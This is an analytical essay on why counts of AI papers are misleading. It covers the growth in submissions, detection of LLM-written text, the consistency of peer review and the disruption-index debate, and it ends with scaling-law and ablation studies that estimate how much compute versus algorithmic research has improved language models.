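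NeurIPS rejected about 16,300 papers in September 2025, shortly before ICLR's deadline. If half of them went to ICLR, which is only an assumption, they made up about 8,100 of its 19,525 submissions, or just over 40%.

Rapid growth in submissions may itself increase resubmission. ICLR had 68% more papers in 2026 than in 2025, but only 18% more reviewers. NeurIPS says that recruiting at this scale brings in less experienced reviewers and makes decisions noisier. Noisier decisions mean that conferences reject more good papers, which gives authors good reason to try again. ICLR mentions junior researchers who are resubmitting a backlog of strong papers after poor reviews.

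### More authors, a wider field and pressure to publish

Part of the growth in papers comes from growth in the number of people writing them. Karl and colleagues note that publications have increased along with active researchers and funding. Attendance gives a rough idea of how fast the community has grown. NeurIPS had 1,354 participants in 2010, according to NeurIPS's *NeurIPS2025 Fact Sheet* (2025), and Stanford HAI gives 26,380 for 2025, including people who attended online. That is 22% a year, so papers per participant may not have risen at all. (Attendance also includes recruiters, students and others who submit nothing.)

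ICLR in 2026 doesn't fit this pattern. Submissions rose 68%, while participants fell from 11,137 to 9,954. Travel costs and location also affect attendance. ICLR says that conferences across the field attribute much of the recent rise in submissions to papers on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. Such papers made up a fifth of its 2026 submissions, or about 3,900, while total submissions increased by 7,922. Even if ICLR had received no such papers in 2025, they would account for only about half of the increase, and the rest would come from papers with at least one author who qualifies as a reviewer.

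More research is also being labeled as AI. By 2024, AI made up 40.9% of all computer science publications in Stanford HAI's count. NeurIPS reports that people with backgrounds from statistical physics to psychology have joined its community. When a statistician submits a paper to NeurIPS instead of a statistics journal, the count of AI papers rises but the amount of research does not. Counting software can have a similar effect. The latest version of the CSO Classifier recognizes newer topics such as generative AI, and CSET trains its models on tags that partly reflect what authors choose to call AI.

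Researchers also have career reasons to publish more. ICLR says that as jobs become more competitive, even established researchers feel pressure to use AI tools to produce many more papers. Karl and colleagues argue that researchers who have to publish regularly tend to choose projects with little risk of a negative result. ICLR's new limits also give newcomers a reason to add a qualified reviewer as a co-author, because this gets them around the one-paper limit. ICLR warns against such "gift authorships", which would not raise the number of papers but would make counts of papers per author less reliable.

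Higher fees can reduce submissions. Goldsmith-Pinkham notes that the American Economic Association raised its journal submission fee for non-members from $200 to $300 between 2015 and 2020. Submissions to its leading journal were still below their 2018 peak in 2025, and he suggests the increase as one possible reason.

### Claims of a sudden surge

By 2026, AI agents could draft whole papers, and some researchers expected the number of papers to explode. Since most counts were already growing, Goldsmith-Pinkham looked for a change in the growth rate:

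| Series | 2022–2024 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% |
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% |
| NBER working papers (economics) | 5% | 9% |

Growth rose by four or five percentage points in the three slower series and did not change in machine learning, where he had expected the biggest jump. The comparison can't isolate the effect of AI tools, because every field had access to them and other things changed too. It does make a general explosion before 2026 unlikely.

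He found a clearer acceleration at SSRN, a repository for economics and finance, where growth rose from roughly 5% to 10% a year. He calls this his weakest evidence because he pieced it together from a few archived web pages. The SSRN figures count all papers on the site, while the arXiv figures count only new ones. If the data are right, the change at SSRN could be larger than it appears, because growth of 10% instead of 5% in the total means the site is adding about twice as many papers relative to its size.

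Goldsmith-Pinkham also warns against counting arXiv papers by the date of their latest update. The mathematical physicist Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, made this mistake and corrected it after a reader pointed it out. He had searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found that recent monthly numbers had nearly doubled. arXiv's default search uses the date of a paper's most recent version, so a paper from 2020 that its authors revise in December 2025 appears as a December 2025 paper. Woit's counts for each December show what happens:

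| December | By latest version | By original submission | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 634 | 800 | 0.79 |
| 2023 | 684 | 811 | 0.84 |
| 2024 | 780 | 815 | 0.96 |
| 2025 | 1,192 | 855 | 1.39 |

In a search by latest version, every revision moves a paper from an older month to a newer one. Older months have had more time to lose papers this way, and the newest months have gained the most. The search therefore tends to show a surge just before the day it is run, even if authors submit the same number of papers every month. From December 2024 to December 2025, the count rose 53% by latest version but 5% by original date.

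In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang repeated the searches with an AI coding tool, extended them back to 2018 and confirmed that the doubling largely disappears. He also checked arXiv's artificial intelligence category, and wrote in a comment on Woit's post that the pile-up of recent revisions is much clearer there. Counting AI papers by latest version is therefore likely to overstate recent growth.

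Woit's corrected numbers still show an increase, though a smaller one. Submissions were 13% higher than a year earlier in both January 2026 and the first half of February. He put this at two to three standard deviations above normal variation, which is suggestive but not conclusive for such a short period.

Steady growth on arXiv is compatible with a 68% jump at ICLR because the two totals count different things. A paper submitted to three conferences adds three to the conference totals but only one to arXiv's, if papers are counted by their original date. Authors can also submit papers to a conference without ever posting them on arXiv, and ICLR may have drawn papers away from other conferences. arXiv's moderators also screen papers before they appear. The physicist Hossenfelder wrote in a comment on Woit's post that changes to arXiv's moderation and endorsement rules had made its submission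 numbers hard to interpret. If moderators reject more papers as submissions rise, arXiv's public count will understate the growth in papers that people are trying to publish.

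## Studies of what the growing number of papers contains

Researchers in a field can publish twice as many papers without making twice as many discoveries. They may split their results into smaller papers, or use language models to write up work they would once have abandoned. Even if the extra papers contain good ideas, other researchers may not have time to find them.

### Researchers' output after they adopt language models

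Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether researchers publish more once they start writing with AI (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, 2025). They collected about 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 from arXiv, bioRxiv (a biology repository) and SSRN. To build a detector of AI-written text, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They dated each author's adoption of a language model to that author's first abstract above a set detection threshold.

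After that month, adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv than similar non-adopters, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The gains were largest, up to 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably save the most effort when a model writes their English. The study excludes the core AI subfields, where output was already growing fast for other reasons, so it is only indirect evidence about AI papers.

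Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object that the dating rule can produce such a rise by itself. The study used the month before an author's first flagged paper as its baseline. That month can't contain a flagged paper, which makes it more likely to be a month with few papers or none. Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p, regardless of who wrote it, and an author's monthly output varies randomly around a constant average. Under a standard model of such variation (the Poisson distribution), expected output in the baseline month is 1 − p times the average. Later months are normal, so output seems to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is an 18% rise if p is 0.15.

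Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the study from arXiv data and found an average rise of about 43%. When they replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find", the rise was 45%. Flagging abstracts at random produced a rise of 35%, and using the original detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT existed produced a rise of 12%.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the distortion is real but argue that it accounts for only part of the rise. The size of the distortion depends on how often the detector flags papers, so they compared their detector with random flagging at the same rate. They also tried methods that avoid the problematic baseline. The table converts their results to percentages.

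| Method | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Original study, arXiv | 36% |
| Excess over random flags at the same rate, main threshold | 13% |
| Excess over random flags at the same rate, stricter threshold | 20% |
| Comparison group that includes future adopters | 7% |
| First half of 2024 against first half of 2022, same authors | 17% or 25%, depending on the threshold |

The last comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed over those two years could have affected it. Kusumegi and colleagues regard the 7% as a lower bound, because future adopters also publish more once they adopt. A rise of 7% to 20% seems a fairer summary than 36%, but even that may not be an effect of the models, since people may adopt them when they have more to write up. The number of machine-learning papers on arXiv was growing by 18% a year, so if adopting a language model had raised every author's output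 by 20%, it would have added about one year of ordinary growth. The models in the study are old, though, and newer ones can do much more of the work.

Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at quality, using publication in a journal or conference as a rough measure. Among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex prose (longer sentences and longer words) were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. This means reviewers can no longer treat sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work, which makes it harder to sort through the growing number of papers. It doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers were worse on average.

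### Machine-written papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS (2026) provides more recent data, but only for small parts of the conference. Its position paper track, for papers that argue for a view, required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organizers checked submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram divides each paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags a window if it estimates a probability above 75% that the window contains AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its windows that are flagged.

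One long window can mix human and machine text, so a paper can score 100% even if AI didn't write every word. When the organizers repeated the test with windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

| Papers | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Position papers 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
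| Position papers 2026, 100-word windows | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Datasets and evaluations 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Datasets and evaluations 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |

With shorter windows, the detector wrongly flags fewer papers but also misses more machine-written text. In a test on ten papers written by ChatGPT, all ten scored 100% with the default windows. With 100-word windows, seven scored at least 90% and none scored 100%. With 50-word windows, none reached 90%. If the detector finds seven in ten machine-written papers at the 100-word setting, the 12.7% would correspond to a true share of about 18%, but ten papers are too few to establish that rate.

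False positives seem to be rare. NeurIPS cites audits that put them below 0.1%. Pangram also gave no score of 50% or more to any of 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release, though that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. The organizers also had a model edit or write ten short passages in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages with permitted edits and none in which AI had written 20% or less of the text.

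The year-on-year comparison is stronger evidence than any single percentage, because the 2025 and 2026 rows for each track use the same settings, apart from the row for 100-word windows. In the datasets and evaluations track, where papers report research, the share scoring at least 90% rose more than tenfold. AI text had clearly become much more common. But Pangram doesn't measure whether the research behind a paper is sound, and a researcher may have used AI to describe a careful experiment.

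### New rules at arXiv and the conferences

The NeurIPS organizers based their policy on the burden on reviewers. An author can generate a plausible paper in minutes, and reviewers then have to work out whether anyone has checked its claims. Besides rejecting the 178 position papers, the organizers requested evidence for 123 others, such as a version history showing the argument before AI edited it. They expect such records to become a normal requirement.

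arXiv chose to limit particular kinds of paper. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. arXiv said that generative AI had made such papers quick to write and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. Turning them away also lowers arXiv's paper count without any change in the amount of research. In January 2026 it also tightened its rules for first-time authors, who could no longer qualify to submit simply by having an academic email address.

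Conferences have generally allowed AI assistance in research papers and held authors responsible for the result. For 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and warned that false statements, including invented references, could lead to rejection. In March 2026, ICML rejected about 500 papers because authors who were also reviewers had used language models for their reviews after agreeing not to. ICLR's limits on submissions for 2027 directly address the number of papers.

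### How consistently reviewers judge papers

One way to adjust for weak papers is to count only those that a leading conference accepts. NeurIPS tested how much acceptance depends on chance in 2014, when two separate committees judged the same 166 submissions and disagreed on 43 (26%). It repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. If both committees had accepted papers at random, at that year's acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35%.

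Because the conference rejects most papers, the committees' agreement on rejections hides much of their inconsistency. In both experiments, the other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one committee accepted. Suppose that each committee accepts 25% of papers, and that the other also accepts half of those. Then both committees accept 12.5% of all papers. A paper that the first committee accepts has a 50% chance of being accepted by the second, while a paper that the first rejects has a chance of 12.5/75, or about 17%. Acceptance is therefore some evidence of quality, but weak evidence.

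Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. The reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The number of accepted papers may therefore be a reasonable count of competent work, but it can't be used to estimate how many important discoveries a field is making.

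Growth in submissions did not obviously make decisions less consistent. NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers in 2021 as in 2014, but the disagreement rate was slightly lower in 2021. Submissions have more than doubled since 2021, and these experiments took place before language models could write papers or reviews.

### Attention in large fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that publishing too many papers can slow a field down. When researchers have too much to read, they judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, so authors have to present their ideas as extensions of well-known work. New ideas also compete with so many others for attention that none may spread through the whole field.

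Chu and Evans studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and 1.8 billion citations. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of leading papers also becomes more stable as fields grow. The correlation between the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and their ranking the next year rises from 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 for one with 100,000.

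Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects plotted, and it shows the same pattern. But ideas in a field can change while its citations stay stable. Thousands of AI papers cite the same few works because they use the same training method or network design, and researchers can spend years building very different systems with these standard tools.

Chu and Evans also found that new papers in large fields can still become among the most cited, but that they do so abruptly. A paper that eventually joins the most-cited 0.1% typically takes nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000. They see this as a failure of the gradual process by which researchers discover good work through each other's references. It might also mean that a large, well-connected field recognizes its most useful papers quickly, and citation data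 alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study can't prove that a field's size causes these patterns. Fields tend to grow as they age, and an older field may have more settled foundations. Chu and Evans found that size matters even after accounting for time, but they could not rule out other causes.

### The dispute over disruptive science

The best-known claim that science is slowing down despite more papers comes from Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They used the CD index, which measures whether later papers that cite a given work also cite the work's own references. If they do, the work is "consolidating", and if they cite it alone, it is "disruptive". For a given paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its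 references. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

The index runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the work, 20 cite both the work and its references, and 20 cite only the references, the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4.

Across 25 million papers, the average disruption index fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010 in the physical sciences, and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew greatly. If these findings are right, almost all of the growth came from papers that extended existing work.

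*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the decline to database errors. If a database has no references for a paper, B and R are zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such entries are more common among older papers. In a random sample of 100 papers with a score of 1 and no recorded references, 93 did have references in the original document. When Holst and colleagues excluded all papers with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

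The same errors may explain why the number of highly disruptive papers was so stable. The faulty entries have the highest possible score, so they all count as highly disruptive.

Park, Leahey and Funk responded in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They applied their critics' correction to their own data and still found that the index fell by 0.082 from 1945 to 2010. They compared this fall with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also objected to the critics' main database because about 20% of the entries they could check were not research. The database includes editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which naturally have no references.

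*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation* states that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, stresses that the remaining decline is large and statistically significant. The critique's final title, which Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) cite as *Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption*, is milder than the title of the 2024 preprint.

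The two positions are closer than they sound. A fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences, although the comparison is rough because the smaller figure also adjusts for changes in citation habits. With more than 20 million papers, even a small decline would be statistically significant. Most of the drop in the original chart was probably an error, but a modest decline probably remains.

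Even if the decline in disruption scores survives every correction, it may not mean slower progress. A Nobel-winning 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which gave chemists and physicists a practical way to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22 on the disruption index because it built on an existing theorem. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index as a measure of innovation. The dispute also has limited relevance to AI. The data end in 2010, before the deep-learning boom, and Park and colleagues mention studies that found rising disruptiveness in young, fast-changing fields, including AI.

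Chu and Evans used a similar index to estimate the share of a field's papers that rank in the top 5% for disruptiveness. The table shows that share multiplied by the number of papers in the field.

| Papers a year in the field | Share that are highly disruptive | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The share falls steeply, but the number still rises about sevenfold when the field grows a hundredfold. If missing references inflate the figures for small fields, which tend to come from earlier years, the real increase would be greater. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that more papers bring more breakthroughs, but with sharply diminishing returns.

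### Scientists who use AI methods

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) examines how AI affects the natural sciences. It covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and excludes computer science, where researchers develop the AI methods themselves. A language model classified about 311,000 of the papers as using AI. Measured against experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1, which accounts for both missed papers and false alarms.

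Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. These ratios are far larger than the disputed gains from language models because the ratios compare different people. Scientists with more funding, data and students are probably more likely to use AI and also to publish a lot. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. "AI" here also includes techniques much older than ChatGPT, such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes.

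To measure breadth, the researchers used a model that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than other papers and were concentrated in areas with plenty of data. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many researchers work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

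The 4.63% figure comes from comparing samples of AI papers with samples of other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and if scientists write them in addition to their other work, the full range of topics may not shrink at all. The narrowing would matter more if AI projects replaced work on questions with little data. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors cited newer papers and more books after adopting language models, which points the other way. Both results may be right, since a scientist can read more widely and still choose a popular topic.

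### Company research that never becomes a paper

Paper counts can also leave out real progress. University researchers still write most AI papers, but according to Stanford HAI's AI Index, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and academia produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code.

This separation grew as companies began to treat their methods as trade secrets. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could use. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave benchmark scores but withheld the model's size, training data and training method. Each document counts as one paper, although only the first explained to other researchers how to build the system.

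Suppose a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. If it keeps the method secret, its models improve but the number of papers doesn't change. A university group may rediscover the method two years later and publish it, so the advance enters the count late. In the meantime, other researchers may write hundreds of papers that test the company's model or compare it with others. Those papers can be useful, but most would appear because of an advance that hadn't been counted.

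Secrecy varies between companies. DeepSeek, for example, has described its training methods in considerable detail and published a paper on its R1 reasoning model in *Nature* in 2025. Still, a slowdown in papers from the leading companies could reflect either fewer discoveries or more secrecy, and paper counts alone can't show which. The same number of papers could also correspond to very different amounts of progress at different times, depending on whether the leading companies were publishing most of their methods or withholding many of them.

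### Production and progress

In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers, researchers and research dollars has grown exponentially while progress, by most available measures, has stayed level or slowed. They argue that progress is now limited by pressure to publish, which pushes researchers toward safe projects, and by the community's lack of time to check results and absorb new ideas. If so, using AI to produce papers faster would not remove these limits, and could make matters worse by adding to the backlog of papers.

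They also worry that accurate predictions from AI might help scientists keep a wrong theory for longer. In the same way, astronomers who placed the Earth at the center of the universe could keep improving their predictions by adding more circles to the planets' orbits.

The evidence for the bottleneck is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. Peer review is inconsistent, machine-written papers shift work from authors to reviewers, and attention in large fields is concentrated on a few papers. The slowdown is harder to establish because the evidence comes from measures like the CD index or from falling research productivity in particular industries. AI also fits the slowdown argument poorly, since its systems improved quickly during the same years in which its papers multiplied. This doesn't prove that the papers caused the improvement, because more computing power and unpublished company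 research also contributed.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a few important papers may justify many minor ones. Nobody can reliably identify the important papers in advance, as the NeurIPS experiments show, so a field may have to fund and publish many projects to get the few that matter. The field could therefore move faster even while the average quality of its papers fell.

One widely used method could justify the cost of all the papers submitted to a conference, even if the others were worthless. Suppose that each of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026 took half a year of one person's work, at a cost of $200,000 a year. The total would be roughly $2 billion. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, so the papers would cover their cost if they made that computing power 0.2% more productive.

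This supports having a large research literature, but not necessarily expanding it. If the groups behind the important papers would have published them anyway, another 20,000 submissions would use more resources without producing more breakthroughs. The reply is strongest if the additional papers have a reasonable chance of being important and other researchers can find the ones that are. In the largest fields, the most successful papers already become widely cited within a year, and language models may help with the search. But language models also make it easier to produce papers that no one needs, and none of these studies has measured which effect is larger.

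## Experiments on what computing power and research contribute to models

Compute and research have grown together, so it is hard to tell from AI's history which of them made models better. Researchers can separate their effects experimentally by training the same design with different amounts of compute, or different designs with the same amount.

### Scaling-law experiments

A language model learns by predicting the next token. It gives every possible token a probability. Its error on one token, usually called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this error over a long text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 14% would have an error of −ln 0.14, or 1.97.

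In a scaling-law experiment, researchers train many models by the same method, vary only the model size and the amount of data, and fit a formula to the final errors. The best-known experiment is by Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022. According to Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is

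L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error due to limited data. Together, these two terms are the reducible error.

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training data. They concluded that developers should increase both at the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had used an earlier scaling law to argue for larger models. Hoffmann's team tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight.

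Hoffmann and colleagues had reached their conclusion by three methods. One was to fit a formula, but the published formula implied about 70 tokens per weight, which did not match the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and refitted the formula. Their version implies about 20 tokens per weight, as the other two methods do.

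They found two causes for the discrepancy. The original paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them, and this made the results look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify such narrow confidence intervals.

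*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports further tests that confirmed Chinchilla's practical advice. It also cites two studies that trace most of the disagreement with Kaplan's law to details such as which weights to count and how to tune small models.

### The effect of ten times the compute

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a compute budget C can choose any N and D whose product is C/6. Minimizing the error under that condition gives

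N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b)).

If you put these back into the formula, both reducible terms shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)). With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the exponent is −0.0952/0.62, or about −0.15. With ten times the compute, the reducible error falls to 10^−0.15, or about 70%, of its previous value.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.34, 0.28 | 0.3478, 0.3658 |
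| Exponent for compute | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Removed by doubling compute | 10% | 12% |
| Removed by ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible error | about 90× | about 50× |

At fivefold growth in training compute a year, halving the reducible error takes two and a half to three years.

The reducible part of the error is already small. In the corrected formula, Chinchilla's error is 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to 1.92. The typical probability that the model assigns to the right token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%, and no amount of compute could raise it above 16.2%.

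### From prediction error to test scores

A small average gain, such as the change from 13.9% to 14.6%, can include a large gain on the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. Errors also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a task of 100 independent steps 37% of the time, compared with 61% if it gets each step right 99.5% of the time.

Tests also have a limited range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models this with an S-shaped curve that puts each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The expected score is 50% when the two are equal, near zero when capability is far below difficulty, and near 100% when it is far above. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

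In their data, capability rises by a fixed amount each time compute multiplies by ten, about 0.39 units on their scale. Suppose a benchmark's curve has a slope of 5 (an assumed value) and a model starts one unit below its difficulty. With steps rounded to 0.4 units, the scores are:

| Training compute | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× | 100,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

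The reducible error falls by about a third at every step, yet the score rises by 4 points at first, then by 46, and finally by 4 again. Someone who looked only at this benchmark would think progress had suddenly sped up and then stalled.

A lower error may also not improve a model's score on a particular test. In an experiment for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han found that a design called NeoX predicted one collection of web text better than the older GPT-2 but scored worse on a set of ten tests at the largest budget. They suspect noise in the test scores.

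### Removing improvements one at a time

Researchers measure an improvement in method by the compute it saves. If the old method needs ten units of compute to reach some level of error and the new one needs five, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured these gains by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and compared how much compute each resulting model needed to reach an error of 5.3.

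| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting weights | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Best schedule for the size of weight changes | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

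The efficiency gains from separate improvements don't multiply when the improvements are combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with older versions of four components. Multiplying the gains measured for each component separately implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient by their fitted curves and 2.7 times by single training runs. From the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the modern Transformer, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, compared with 21.7-fold from multiplication. They attribute the difference to the separate tests, in which a modern system with one old part loses efficiency from the mismatch as well as from the part's age.

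Other studies suggest gains of up to 3× from better datasets, about 1.7× from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and about 2× from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their weights for each token. Even with all of these, the total gain at small scale stays below 100×, compared with an earlier study's estimate of 22,000× for 2012 to 2023.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for the missing gains at larger scales. They trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million weights and measured how fast each design's reducible error fell as compute rose. The scaling exponents were −0.067 for the LSTM, −0.089 for the Retro Transformer and −0.093 for the modern Transformer.

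The two Transformers have nearly parallel curves, so the later improvements help about equally at any scale. The LSTM's curve is much flatter. The exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9× at a high level of error to 29× at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77×.

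Switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's also matters more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues used the two formulas to calculate the gain, without training any models. Their equation gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (their figure for a typical notable model in 2023) and about 7× at 10^23 FLOP. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

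At the 2023 level of compute, the parts add up as follows. The shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements may account for the rest.

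The weak point of these estimates is how far they extrapolate. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimates reach five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger than they measured, while keeping the curves matched to the data at 10^16 FLOP. The total gain then lies between 485× and 35,860×, and the two scale-dependent changes account for most of it in either case.

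Few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs for large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap with Transformers. Similarly, SGD looked much worse than newer optimizers for training Transformers until researchers found better settings. Earlier studies disagree about whether a model's design can change the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite one study on speech that found Transformers scale better than LSTMs, and others that found little difference between designs.

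The estimated share of scale-dependent gains could also be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies in which this gain increases with compute. Their estimates differ, at 7× for 10^22 FLOP and 20× for 10^20 FLOP, but both exceed 2×.

### Consequences for paper counts and chips

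If these results are roughly right, the number of papers is a poor measure of how much methods have improved. The Transformer came from one 2017 paper and accounts for 72% of the measured gain, while each component that Gundlach and colleagues tested separately reduced the compute needed by less than half. Adding up the gains reported in papers would exaggerate progress, because the gains overlap.

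The other papers may still have been useful in ways that a measure of compute saved at a fixed error doesn't capture. Patel and Han argue that work on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable at all, since big training runs tend to break down in ways that small ones don't. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules, which save little compute but make training more stable.

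The move to the Transformer increased efficiency about 77× at 2017 levels of compute and 352× at 2023 levels. The difference between those gains required only more compute, not a new discovery, so part of what analysts have measured as research progress came from faster chips and larger budgets. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach study, Forethought puts the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400×, compared with 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute at that level lengthens the time it takes for efficiency to double from about 7 months to 13.

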